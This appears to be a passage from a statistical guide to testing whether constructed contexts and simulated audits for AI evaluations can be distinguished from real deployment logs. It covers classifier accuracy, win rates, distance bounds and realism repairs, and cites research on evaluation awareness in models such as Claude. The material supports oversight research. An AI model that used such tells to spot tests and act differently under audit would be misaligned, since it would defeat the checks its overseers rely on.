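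A z of 2.3 is still significant, but chance would produce such a result about once in 100 tests (one-sided p ≈ 0.01) instead of once in 60,000. If ρ were 0.5, z would be 1.63, just short of the 5% cut-off. The fine-tuned model's 71% is much stronger evidence, with a z of about 8 even after adjusting for a correlation of 0.2.

Testers can estimate ρ from the held-out results by measuring how much more similar the classifier's accuracy is within groups than between them. They should estimate it separately for users and templates, because twenty versions of one outline may well resemble each other more than four weeks of one person's life do.

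Generating more contexts from the same templates adds very little to the effective sample size. With ρ at 0.2, the 600 held-out constructed contexts are equivalent to 125 independent ones. Generating 6,000 from the same 30 templates would raise this to 147, and the limit for any number of contexts is 30/0.2 = 150. If the testers instead wrote 150 held-out templates and filled in each one four times, the resulting 600 contexts would be equivalent to 375 independent ones, and z for the linear model would rise to about 3.3.

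The adjustment also applies when planning a test. Detecting a true accuracy of 55% with 80% power takes 617 independent contexts, or about 1,975 with an average design effect of 3.2. The testers have 1,200 contexts, which gives them about 62% power.

### Splitting and resampling whole groups

The testers split the data by user and template, but the held-out set still contains groups of contexts that share a user or template, so the p-value and the margin of error need a separate correction for this grouping.

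One method is to resample whole groups:

1. Draw 150 users at random from the 150 held-out users, allowing repeats, and take all four contexts from each.
2. Draw 30 templates from the 30 held-out templates in the same way, with all 20 contexts from each.
3. Calculate the classifier's accuracy on this new set without retraining.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the accuracies is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

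With a correlation of 0.2, the linear model's interval would run from about 51% to 61%. Resampling individual contexts would give about 53% to 59%, which is too narrow. Even the wider interval is probably a little too narrow, because 30 templates give only a rough estimate of how much templates vary.

A quicker check needs no resampling. For each user and each template, the testers calculate the share of contexts that the classifier labelled "constructed". They then compare the 150 user shares with the 30 template shares, using a t-test that allows unequal variances. Each user or template counts once, and the result is close to the adjusted z of 2.3.

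Permutation tests, which shuffle the labels, also need to account for groups of related contexts. Kim and colleagues describe two versions. A half-permutation test keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the held-out labels. A full-permutation test shuffles all the labels and retrains the classifier each time, which may be more powerful but can take days with a fine-tuned model. Either is valid when examples are independent. But if testers shuffle the labels of individual contexts, they break up the groups and get a result close to the misleading z of 4.2.

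In the real-versus-real control, testers can shuffle the labels of whole users because every user has four contexts. In the main test, a group of four contexts and a group of 20 are not interchangeable even if the contexts are equally realistic, so resampling or the t-test is safer. If the classifier is a random forest, each tree also has to leave out whole users and templates. Otherwise, the trees that did not train on a given context will have trained on others from the same user or template.

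### A human test with repeated raters

The same problem arises when people or models judge many examples each. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic business meetings, with related emails, slides and earlier meetings, to test automatic notetakers. To check realism, they showed raters who work with meeting transcripts one real and one synthetic excerpt of 150–300 words and asked which was synthetic. They kept the answers of 24 raters who passed two attention checks.

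The raters were right in 213 of 378 comparisons, or 56.3%. Porada and colleagues report a p-value of 0.016 for this result against 50%, and describe the calculation as naive. A control set was much easier to detect, with 43 of 54 correct. It was written by a smaller model, without the revisions that made the OSynth meetings more realistic.

It is naive because each rater made about 16 of the comparisons, and some people are better at the task than others. If the correlation within raters were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 14.75 × 0.05 = 1.74, and the 378 comparisons would be equivalent to about 218 independent ones. The z-score would fall from 2.5 to 1.9, and the two-sided p-value would rise to about 0.06. The real correlation might be higher or lower, but even one this small would put the p-value above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence would be weaker still if several raters saw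 the same excerpts.

In a separate check, Porada and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 full transcripts one at a time, 50 real and 50 synthetic. It labelled all the real ones correctly but only nine of the synthetic ones, an accuracy of 59%. They treat this as a sign that the synthetic meetings lack obvious tells. The result is weak evidence of a difference, since under a binomial calculation chance would give 59 or more correct about once in 23 tests.

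The separate error rates are stronger evidence of a difference between real and synthetic transcripts than the overall accuracy is. The judge labelled only nine transcripts synthetic, so its accuracy could be at most 59%, and it reached that maximum because all nine labels were right. If the real and synthetic transcripts were indistinguishable, all nine flagged transcripts would be synthetic in only about one in 760 tests. This figure comes from Fisher's exact test, which still assumes that the transcripts are independent.

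Hediger and colleagues explain why the two answers differ. The binomial calculation allows for more chance variation than there is when a classifier strongly favours one label. They recommend a standard error that uses the error rates on the two samples separately:

standard error = ½ √( e₀(1 − e₀)/n₀ + e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ )

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates on the real and constructed contexts, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of each. A large-sample test with this standard error has at least as much power as one that uses overall accuracy. For grouped data, testers can multiply each term under the root by its own design effect. When an error rate is exactly 0, as it was for GPT-5.4 on real meetings, an exact test is more reliable.

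### Rare tells

Some flaws affect very few contexts. Suppose 2% of constructed contexts contain a note in which the generator refers to its own instructions, and no real context does. The total variation distance from this flaw is 0.02, so a classifier that relies on it alone can reach at most (1 + 0.02)/2 = 51% accuracy. By the power formula, an accuracy test would need 15,455 held-out contexts to detect the flaw reliably.

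Counting occurrences of the tell directly takes far fewer contexts than testing the classifier's accuracy. If the tell were equally common in real and constructed contexts, and the two samples were the same size, the chance that five occurrences would all fall in the constructed sample would be about (½)⁵, or 3%. About 340 contexts of each kind give an 80% chance of finding at least five occurrences. The accuracy test needs more contexts because it combines a few certain identifications with hundreds of random guesses on contexts without the tell.

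Testers can search the training contexts for candidate tells, write down the ones they want to test, and then count them in the held-out set. If they choose a tell because it stands out in the held-out set, the 3% is meaningless, since some phrase will nearly always appear five times in one sample and never in the other by chance.

The testers also need to check where the occurrences come from. In the invented example, 2% of the held-out constructed contexts is 12 contexts, and a single template supplies 20, so all 12 could come from one template. If they did, the testers should fix that template, but they would have little evidence about how often their templates have this flaw.

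A tell that never appears in a sample may still have a true rate above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of missing it in n independent contexts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n with 95% confidence, so finding no tells in 600 independent contexts would rule out rates above about 0.5%. But if the 600 contexts were built from 30 templates and the tell depends mainly on the template, the effective sample size is only 30, and up to about 10% of templates could produce the tell.

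The bound applies to real logs too. An event that never appears in the logs of 150 users may still happen to about 2% of users, so testers should not assume that a strange event in a constructed history never occurs in real use.

### The dispute over accuracy as a statistic

Statisticians disagree about whether classifier accuracy is a good way to detect a difference between two samples. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, argue that it wastes data. They compared accuracy tests with location tests, which check whether two samples have different averages. In simulations with 40 examples and 23 measurements per example, the location tests usually had more power. On brain scans of people listening to voices and other sounds, a location test found 1,232 regions that responded differently and an accuracy test found 441, with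 399 regions found by both.

Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest four causes:

- Accuracy can take only a limited number of values. With 40 independent guesses, a cut-off of 25 correct has a false alarm rate of 7.7% and a cut-off of 26 has a rate of 4.0%, so a test at the 5% level has to use the stricter one.
- Their simulations mostly involved differences in averages, which location tests are designed to find.
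- Holding out data for testing leaves less for training.
- Settings that make a classifier predict well can smooth away a faint signal that a test could have used.

The first cause hardly matters with 1,200 held-out contexts, but it matters for a judge that compares 40 pairs. The second makes the comparison less relevant to constructed contexts, which may match real ones on every average and still contain contradictions between sessions. Rosenblatt and colleagues correctly answer that a location test can use the same complex features as a classifier, but somebody still has to choose or learn those features.

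They also calculated that an accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as much data as Hotelling's test, a standard location test. They used formulas from Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman's early draft, *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (2016). The final version, by Kim and colleagues, gives a minimum of √π, or about 1.77, times as much data. This ratio applies to normal distributions that differ only in their means, where Hotelling's test performs best. The accuracy test's disadvantage is smaller when the distributions have heavier tails, meaning more extreme values.

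Kim and colleagues also show that, in this setting, the data an accuracy test needs grow no faster than for the best possible test as the number of features grows or the difference shrinks, apart from the constant factor. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) proves that accuracy tests with nearly optimal sample sizes exist for several families of distributions. But a proof that some good classifier exists does not show that a particular fine-tuned language model is one. Needing 1.77 times as much data is also a serious drawback for a team with 300 users.

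Kim and colleagues recommend a purpose-built test when data are scarce and the analyst can specify the likely difference, and a classifier when data are plentiful or highly structured and the difference is hard to specify. Constructed contexts partly fit both cases, because long histories are scarce but highly structured. Testers can reasonably use both methods. If they suspect their memory stores contain too few out-of-date entries, they can directly compare the average share of such entries in constructed and real stores, and use a classifier to look for flaws they have not thought of.

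Another option is to keep the classifier but use its scores instead of its accuracy. Accuracy treats a context with a 51% estimated probability of being constructed the same as one with 99.9%. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that this discards the classifier's confidence and greatly increases the variance of the result.

The usual score is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability that a context is constructed. It is 0 when p is ½ and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Testers average the logits within each user or template, then compare the averages for the real and constructed groups. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) favours this method because an ideal network's logit is the logarithm of how many times more likely an example is under one distribution than the other. The examples that best separate the samples therefore count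 the most, which should help detect rare tells.

Liu, Xu and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, two of them simulated, at one sample size each. Average power was 0.553 for accuracy, 0.658 for the mean score and 0.761 for their own learned similarity measure. But accuracy did better than the mean score on data from simulated particle collisions, with a power of 0.592 compared with 0.447 at 5,000 examples. An overconfident network can give a few contexts extreme logits that dominate the average, so a test that compares only the ranks of the scores is a sensible backup.

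Testers can use scores to decide whether a difference exists and still report accuracy, which is easier to interpret.

### Looking at the data more than once

Suppose the testers collect held-out contexts in five equal batches, run a one-sided test at the 5% level after each batch, and stop as soon as the result is significant. If constructed and real contexts don't differ, the chance of a false alarm is about 13%, because the accuracy could exceed the cut-off by luck at any of the five tests.

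Trying different analyses on the same held-out set has a similar effect. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests on the same contexts overlap, so the real figure is usually lower, but still well above 5%. The step-by-step comparison of feature groups in the invented example used nine sets of features, so a small jump at one step is weak evidence by itself.

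People who build constructed contexts usually hope for a score that is not significant, and repeated testing can also mislead them. If a test has 80% power, flawed contexts pass it 20% of the time. A team that makes three rounds of useless changes and tests each round on fresh data has a 49% chance of at least one pass, and may conclude that the last change worked.

The simplest protection is to fix the number of contexts and the analysis in advance and run the test once. Testers who want to check progress can divide the 5% significance level between several tests, using 1% for each of five. This requires a larger sample. A single test at the 1% level needs about 1,000 independent contexts to detect a true accuracy of 55% with 80% power, compared with 617 at the 5% level. Testers can also keep some users and templates unexamined until the contexts are finished, and base the reported result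 on those alone.

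## Reading accuracy as a measure of realism

In the invented example, the fine-tuned model labels 71% of the held-out contexts correctly, which is strong evidence that the constructed contexts differ from the real ones. The accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the two, but no upper bound, because a better classifier might separate them more accurately.

### The lower bound

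On balanced samples, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. A classifier's true accuracy, a, cannot exceed this, so

TV ≥ 2a − 1.

*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) gives a short proof of this formula for any deterministic classifier. The bound is 0.12 for the linear model, which was 56% accurate, and 0.42 for the fine-tuned model, which was 71% accurate.

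Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, describe TV as the share of one distribution that would have to change for it to match the other. If TV is at least 0.42, the testers would have to replace at least 42% of the contexts their method produces, even if they chose the replacements perfectly.

The formula applies to the true accuracy, but the measured accuracy may be too high by chance, so it is safer to use the lower confidence limit. The linear model's standard error is 2.58 percentage points after adjusting for repeated users and templates, so its one-sided 95% lower limit is about 51.8%. Using that limit lowers its TV bound from 0.12 to 0.04. With the same standard error, the fine-tuned model's bound falls from 0.42 to 0.34. Testers who want to report the higher of two classifiers' bounds can use a 97.5% limit for each, which lowers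 the fine-tuned model's bound to 0.32.

If the samples are unequal in size, overall accuracy can mislead. With 900 real and 100 constructed contexts, a classifier that calls everything real is right 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Michel and Näf's version of the bound avoids this problem:

TV ≥ (accuracy on real contexts) + (accuracy on constructed contexts) − 1.

Here that is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

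No similar formula gives an upper bound. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that TV exceeds 2a − 1 by exactly twice the gap between the best possible accuracy and the classifier's own. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy for long histories, so the gap is unknown. If the testers had stopped at the linear model, they would have reported a bound of 0.12 and missed at least another 0.30 of TV, going by the measured accuracies. A third classifier might raise the bound again, so the testers can say that TV is probably at least 0.34 but not that their contexts are 66% realistic.

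### Converting a win rate into a distance

A judge that compares pairs of contexts has an easier task than a classifier that receives one context at a time, because a tell in either context can reveal the answer. Treating a realism win rate of 32.8% as an accuracy of 67.2% in the formula above would therefore give a bound of 0.34, which is too high.

The correct bound comes from the overlap between the two distributions. They share 1 − TV of their probability, so we can think of each context as coming from the shared part with probability 1 − TV, and otherwise from a part that belongs only to its own distribution. If the testers pair real and constructed contexts at random, both come from the shared part with probability (1 − TV)². The judge then has no information about which is which, and will pick the constructed context half the time if each pair appears in both orders. Even if the judge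 is right about every other pair, the win rate w satisfies

w ≥ ½ (1 − TV)², and so TV ≥ 1 − √(2w).

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves an equivalent limit for detectors of AI-written text. It shows that a detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. For a judge that scores each context and picks the one that seems more real, the AUROC is 1 − w. The paper also constructs a case that reaches the limit, so no stronger formula can hold in general.

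Kissane and colleagues measured win rates of 4.6% before adding real deployment materials and 32.8% after, which give bounds of about 0.70 and 0.19. These bounds are not adjusted for sampling error, which could be large with five scenarios and one programmer's sessions. If the true win rate after adding the materials were 40%, the bound would be 0.11.

If testers pair contexts by task instead of at random, the same formula gives a lower bound on the average distance between real and constructed contexts within a task. Ahlqvist and colleagues matched coding sessions by task, and the simulations won less than 20% of comparisons on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The average distance within a task was therefore at least 0.37, again without accounting for sampling error.

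### Results on the wrong side of 50%

An accuracy reliably below 50% is also evidence of a difference, since identical distributions would give an average of 50%. A classifier that is right 44% of the time would be right 56% of the time if the testers reversed its answers, so it gives the same bound of 0.12.

Cross-validation can produce low accuracy even when constructed and real contexts don't differ. If testers leave one context out of a balanced pool, train on the rest, and repeat this for every context, the training set always contains one more context of the opposite kind. A classifier that finds no pattern and guesses the more common label will then be wrong every time. A fixed held-out set avoids this.

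Judges' accuracy falls below 50% more often than that of trained classifiers. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 compared audits of itself with real transcripts. It picked the audit as more realistic in 66% of pairs, and in 83% after the researchers used its feedback to revise the simulated messages.

A win rate of 83% means that the audits matched the features Haiku associates with real transcripts better than real transcripts did, since no audit can resemble real use more closely than real use itself. For a win rate above 50%, the bound uses 1 − w in place of w, which gives 0.18 for the first set of audits and 0.42 for the second. By this measure, the revisions made the audits easier to separate from real use, although Haiku mistook the differences for signs of real use.

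The reference transcripts may be part of the reason, because half of them were WildChat conversations with harmful requests or users in unusual situations, and models often mistake such conversations for tests. When Haiku compared simulated versions of ordinary coding tasks with 50 real coding sessions, the simulations won 46.9% of comparisons before similar revisions and 51.4% after. Testers who use win rates to improve their contexts should aim for the rate that real logs get against the same reference set, and treat a rate far above it as a warning.

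### Why scores from different tests are hard to compare

Each win rate depends on the judge. In the same experiment, baseline audits won 12% of comparisons on Sonnet 4.6 and 3% on Opus 4.7, with each model again judging its own audits. The lower bounds on the distance are 0.18 for Haiku, 0.51 for Sonnet and 0.76 for Opus. A true distance of 0.8 for all three models would be consistent with these bounds, so Haiku may be the worst judge rather than the model with the most realistic audits.

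Ahlqvist and colleagues checked this by swapping judges, so that GPT-5.5 judged the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judged those of GPT-5.5. The combination of their two methods came first under both judges, but the win rates and the ranking of the individual methods changed. Some win rates, especially for Opus 4.7, also changed when the researchers put the system prompt and tool definitions before the conversation instead of after it.

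Changing the reference logs changes the distance being measured, whereas changing the judge only changes how much of that distance the test detects. The distances from the constructed contexts to two sets of logs can differ by as much as the distance between the two sets. So if two companies each report a win rate of 30% against their own logs, we learn almost nothing about whose contexts are more realistic.

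Even with one judge, win rates may not put contexts in a consistent order. Ahlqvist and colleagues simulated 50 real coding tasks on Opus 4.7 with and without a real coding program around the target. Averaged over five versions of the experiment, simulations with the program won 13.6% of comparisons against the real sessions, and those without it won 15.8%. But when the judge compared the two kinds of simulation directly, it preferred those with the program 59.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that different transcripts may be convincing in different ways, so no single scale of realism would fit all the comparisons.

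Comparisons between old and new constructed contexts are safest when testers keep everything else the same, including the judge or classifier settings, the prompt, the format, the reference logs and the context length.

### Reading the real-versus-real control

Testers can use the real-versus-real control to judge whether a given accuracy is large. In the invented example, the testers run the fine-tuned model on two divisions of the real contexts, then repeat the main test with a sample of the same size:

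| Comparison | Accuracy | Bound on TV, before sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves of the users | 51% | 0.02 |
| First two weeks against last two weeks | 55% | 0.10 |
| Real against constructed | 65% | 0.30 |

The 51% accuracy on random halves is well within the range of chance for 600 held-out contexts, so the procedure seems sound. The classifier separates constructed contexts from real ones more easily than it separates one fortnight of real contexts from the next.

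The testers should not treat the 10-point gap between the two accuracies as the effect of construction. Each accuracy gives only a lower bound on the difference being tested, and the classifier may detect one kind of difference better than the other. The differences may also be unrelated. Real use might change because people start asking about tax returns, while the constructed contexts stand out because their users never make typing errors. In that case, the constructed contexts would have a flaw that real contexts lack, even if both tests scored 65%. The testers should therefore check which features the classifier uses in each test.

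When a judge is used, the benchmark is the control's win rate instead of 50%. Lim and Neo compared each continued coding session with the untouched session it came from. The continued sessions' win rate differed by an average of −1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.0 to +1.5). The interval is based on only ten source sessions, but it makes a loss of much more than 4 points unlikely. The judge could detect at least some constructed material, since audits built from scratch did much worse.

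They also broke the difference down by scenario and target model. In eight of the nine combinations, it was within two standard errors of zero. In the ninth, where DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a user who only asked questions, the audits scored 5.5 points below their sources. One such exception is not surprising, because if the nine results were independent and there were no real differences, chance would put at least one result more than two standard errors from zero in more than a third of such studies.

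### How small differences add up

A long context gives a classifier many chances to find a difference. The squared Hellinger distance is a convenient way to calculate how these chances add up. For a single turn x, with probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in constructed contexts, it is

h = ½ Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))² = 1 − Σ √(p(x) q(x)),

where the sums run over every possible turn. Like TV, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for fully separable ones.

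Suppose that turns are independent and each has h = 0.001. For example, this would be true if 50% of real messages and 54.5% of constructed messages ended with a full stop, and the messages differed in no other way. A classifier given one message could be right at most 52% of the time.

Let B stand for the last sum in the formula, which measures how much the distributions overlap. For one turn, B = 1 − h = 0.999. The probability of a whole sequence of independent turns is the product of the separate probabilities, so for n turns the overlap is

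Bₙ = (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.999ⁿ.

Two inequalities turn this into limits on TV. First, the smaller of p and q is never more than √(pq). Adding up the smaller of the two over every possible sequence gives 1 − TV, so 1 − TV ≤ Bₙ. Second, p − q = (√p − √q)(√p + √q). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the sum of a product, then gives

(2 TV)² ≤ Σ (√p − √q)² × Σ (√p + √q)² = (2 − 2Bₙ)(2 + 2Bₙ).

Together,

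1 − Bₙ ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − Bₙ²).

The best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which gives these limits:

| Turns | Overlap Bₙ | Lower limit on best accuracy | Upper limit on best accuracy | Full-stop example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 50.5% | 57% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.905 | 55% | 71% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 82% | 96% | 92% |

The limits are far apart because different kinds of difference between the turns can give the same h. A common but faint tell, such as the full stops, gives an accuracy near the upper limit. The lower limit applies to rare but conclusive tells. Suppose one real turn in 1,000 contains something that never appears in constructed contexts, and one constructed turn in 1,000 contains something that never appears in real ones. Most sequences of 100 turns then contain neither, so the classifier has to guess on them.

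In both cases, a difference that is almost undetectable in one turn becomes easy to detect in 1,000. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes the same argument about bots on Twitter. A detector that cannot classify one sentence may still classify an account from enough of its sentences. If the sentences are independent, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as their number grows.

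### What dependence between turns changes

Turns in a real history are not independent, and this can slow the growth in accuracy or speed it up.

Accuracy grows more slowly when later turns repeat information from earlier ones. A person who ends one message with a full stop will probably end the next one the same way. If the correlation between any two messages from the same user were 0.05, the design effect for 1,000 messages would be 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, so they would carry about as much information as 20 independent messages. A classifier that counted full stops would then be right about 58% of the time, instead of 92% if the messages were independent. Adding more messages from the same user would barely help, because they would mostly repeat the same habits. More information about punctuation would have to come from other users.

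Growth is faster when the samples differ in how turns relate to each other, as with the contradictions about diet in the earlier example. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a similar case, in which a prompt generator made individual user messages harder to tell from real ones but did not make long audits more realistic. The judge's reasoning pointed to the audits' narrative structure and harmful scenarios.

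Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest faster growth. Their classifier was 52.8% accurate after one message, which corresponds to a TV of 0.056. If ten messages were independent and each differed by that much, TV could be at most 1 − (1 − 0.056)¹⁰ = 0.44, which corresponds to an accuracy of 72%. The classifier reached 79.5%. Unless it missed much of the difference in the first message, later messages must have differed more or the relationships between messages must have helped it.

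*Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that extra text cannot lower the best possible accuracy, even when parts of the text depend on one another. A trained classifier can still get worse with more text.

### Reporting a curve over length

A single accuracy therefore means little without the length of the contexts. An accuracy of 60% on ten turns is a much worse sign than 60% on 1,000 turns, because the difference has far more room to grow. Testers should report accuracy at several lengths, up to the longest context they plan to give the target model:

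1. Choose the lengths in advance, for example 10, 30, 100 and 300 turns.
2. Keep only real and constructed contexts that reach the longest length, so that every point on the curve covers the same users and templates.
3. Cut both samples to each length in the same way. Keeping the most recent turns is usually best, because the test continues from them.
4. Train and score the classifier separately at each length, with the same split.
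5. Run the real-versus-real control at each length too.

Without step 3, the classifier can use length as a cue. Ahlqvist and colleagues met a version of this problem when they gave the auditor a much larger budget of turns and picked the most realistic transcripts. These were three to five times as long as standard audits. On Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, they won hardly more comparisons than the standard audits, and the researchers suggest that length could be the reason. Turns also vary in size, so testers should check that the matched samples have similar word counts. If constructed users write twice as much per turn, that is a real flaw, but it will affect every point on the curve.

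In the invented example, the curve at the control's sample size might look like this:

| Turns kept | Real against constructed | First two weeks against last two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 51% |
| 30 | 57% | 52% |
| 100 | 62% | 54% |
| 300 | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two columns grows from 2 points to 10. If the testers had seen only the ten-turn result, they might have concluded that their contexts were nearly as good as real ones.

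The curve for constructed contexts is flattening by 300 turns. Later turns may add little new information, or the classifier may not be using what they add. The testers can find out which by planting a known tell in the oldest turns and checking whether the classifier detects it. They should also not extrapolate the curve beyond the lengths they tested, since some tells, such as a user who never changes jobs in a year, may appear only in longer histories.

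### What the classifier's scores add

Contexts with very different flaws can produce the same accuracy. Suppose 42% of constructed contexts contain an unmistakable error and the rest are perfect. The best classifier labels every real context correctly and catches only the flawed 42%, for an accuracy of 71%. Now suppose instead that constructed contexts tend to be slightly too tidy, with tidiness appearing in 71% of them and 29% of real ones. The best classifier is again right 71% of the time. TV is 0.42 in both cases. A perfect pairwise judge would not distinguish the two cases either, since the win rate would be 29% in both.

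The classifier's scores distinguish the two cases. In the first, 42% of the constructed contexts get a score of 1, meaning certainly constructed, and all the remaining contexts, constructed and real, get 0.37. In the second, every context gets either 0.29 or 0.71. Testers could fix the first set by finding and removing the flawed contexts, but to fix the second they would have to change how they write the contexts.

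Testers can start by plotting the scores of real and constructed contexts separately, then grouping the constructed ones by template. In the invented example, the fine-tuned model correctly labels 480 of the 600 real contexts and 372 of the 600 constructed ones. Ten of the 30 held-out templates produced 200 of the constructed contexts, and the model labels 195 of those correctly. For the other 20 templates, it labels 177 of 400 contexts as constructed, or 44%, compared with 20% of real contexts. The ten worst templates need attention first, but replacing them would not be enough. The testers picked out these ten after seeing the results, so the 44% is probably a little low, and they would need new templates to check it.

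The scores can also reveal a difference that accuracy misses. Michel and Näf simulated two samples of 10,000 examples with 12 measurements each. The samples came from the same distribution, except that about 1% of the second sample came from a shifted one. They trained a random forest to separate the samples. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the forest did no better than chance (p = 0.65). With a cut-off of 0.7, it flagged 75 examples from the second sample and 13 from the first (p = 0.0009).

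The higher cut-off works because it ignores the thousands of examples that the forest classifies no better than chance. But testers who try many cut-offs on the held-out set and keep the best one will overstate the difference. To avoid this, they can choose the cut-off on validation data, or use Michel and Näf's adaptive method, which searches every cut-off and corrects for the search. On the simulated data, the adaptive method gave a lower bound on TV of 0.0022, while the method with a fixed cut-off of ½ gave zero. Both methods assume independent examples, so testers whose data contains repeated users and templates should apply them to only one context from each user and template.

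Cai and colleagues also propose using the variance of the classifier's scores as a test statistic. If the two distributions are identical and the samples are balanced, an ideal classifier gives every context a score of ½, so any spread in its scores indicates a difference. An actual classifier's scores vary even when the distributions are identical, so the researchers shuffle the labels to see how much spread arises by chance. In their experiments, this test sometimes did slightly better, particularly with random forests, than their main test, which averages the logarithm of the odds.

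TV is also the average of |2s − 1| over all contexts, where s is an ideal classifier's score. In the tidiness case, every score is 0.21 away from ½, so the average is 0.42. This calculation does not give a reliable bound, because an overconfident classifier will exaggerate the distance. Testers can check for overconfidence by grouping held-out contexts with similar scores. Of those that score about 0.9, roughly 90% should be constructed.

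Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend looking at the examples that the classifier labelled with the most and least confidence. Testers might read the 20 constructed contexts that the classifier scored as most likely to be constructed, to find obvious tells, and the 20 it scored as least likely, to see what the generator does well. Real contexts with high scores are useful too. If a real context with long, orderly user messages gets a very high score, the testers learn that some real users write this way, but that their constructed sample probably contains too many who do.

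## Repairing the contexts and checking model behaviour

In the invented example, the fine-tuned model nearly always recognises contexts from ten of the held-out templates. The testers begin their repairs by reading the 20 constructed contexts it labelled most confidently.

In 15 of the 20, the user gives their age, job and family situation in the first message. The testers find introductions like this in 180 of the 200 contexts from the ten worst templates, 32 of the other 400 constructed contexts and 24 of the 600 real ones. The target model would receive the same messages, so this tell does not come from processing and the testers need to fix it.

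### Repairing and retesting

The testers should change the generator's instructions rather than edit the finished contexts. If they delete the introductions, later sessions will refer to things the user never mentioned, and the memory store will contain entries with no source. They should instead have the generator spread personal details over several sessions and mention each one where a request calls for it.

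About 4% of real contexts open with an introduction, so testers should also aim for that rate in constructed contexts instead of zero. Out-of-date entries make up 12% of real memory stores but 1% of constructed ones, so testers should raise that rate too. The generator could write a history in which the user changes jobs, then leave the old job in the store. Entries that testers falsify at random may conflict with the conversations in ways that no real memory system would produce.

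Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to the auditing program, describes similar repairs to its seeds, the short instructions that tell the auditor what to stage. Vague seeds had led the auditor to invent implausible details, so the developers added specific names, places and background. They also removed wording that implied a lack of oversight and moved opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation.

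After each repair, the testers need to repeat the test:

1. Generate a complete new set of constructed contexts and discard the old set.
2. Train a new classifier from scratch on the repaired contexts and the real ones.
3. Score it on users and templates that nobody has examined.
4. Score the original classifier on the same contexts, for comparison.
5. Read the new classifier's most confident answers and look for the next tell.

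The testers in the invented example might get these results:

| Constructed contexts | Original classifier | Newly trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 71% | – |
| After one round | 56% | 65% |
| After two rounds | 54% | 61% |

The original classifier learned to rely on introductions and tidy memory stores, so its accuracy falls once those cues are gone. The new classifier has to use other cues, and after the first round it learns that constructed users nearly always accept the assistant's first answer, a pattern the original classifier had little reason to learn.

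Each round uses up a held-out set, in this case 150 users and 30 templates. The real users from earlier rounds can join the training set, but the next held-out set has to come from new users. A team with few users can run only a few rounds, so it should fix every tell it can find before testing again.

### How a repair can fool one classifier

Suppose the testers skip the repairs and use the original classifier as a filter. It labels 80% of real contexts as real, but only 38% of constructed ones. Out of 200 new constructed contexts, about 76 would pass as real and 124 would not. If the testers keep the 76 and only 19 of the others, 80% of the remaining 95 contexts pass, the same as for real ones. The classifier's accuracy is then

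½ (0.80 + 0.20) = 50%.

The filter has changed how many contexts pass, but the ones that pass are no more realistic than before. Let d₁ be the total variation distance between real and constructed contexts among those that pass, and d₂ the distance among those that fail. The distance that remains after filtering is

TV = 0.8 d₁ + 0.2 d₂.

If d₁ and d₂ are both 0.3, the remaining distance is 0.3, and a new classifier could reach 65% accuracy while the old one scores 50%. The testers can bring one classifier's accuracy down to chance by matching a single number, the share of contexts that it calls real, but they would have to match the probability of every possible context to bring the distance down to zero.

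Training a generator against a fixed classifier causes the same problem more quickly. Gul and colleagues' simulator learned to fool such a classifier in 75 steps. Retraining the classifier after every round helps, but a new classifier of the same type may miss the same flaws. If its window covers only the last few sessions, for example, retraining won't reveal a flaw in the first session. It is therefore sensible to reserve one type of classifier for testing the final result.

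### Automating the repairs

Testers can also have a language model find and fix flaws as the context is being written. Anthropic added a realism filter to Petri that does this. A prompted model checks each of the auditor's actions before it reaches the target model, and requests a rewrite if the action seems too implausible. On Claude models, the filter reduced the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the improved seeds reduced it by 21.7%, and the two together reduced it by 47.3%.

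Ahlqvist and colleagues developed a more intensive method called critique refinement. It uses further copies of the target model to improve each of the auditor's actions, such as a user message or the result of a tool call:

1. The auditor drafts its next action.
2. A copy of the target reads the transcript with the draft added, and writes a critique of what would make it more like real deployment.
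3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. A copy of the target compares the two versions and picks the one that seems more likely to come from real use.
5. The auditor revises the winner again, for a fixed number of rounds.

In the main version, the auditor writes four drafts, revises each of them twice, and enters the four results in a knockout contest. This takes about 31 model calls for each of the auditor's turns instead of one. The researchers tested it on 149 seeds and measured the realism win rate with the target as the judge:

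| Target model | Standard audits | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

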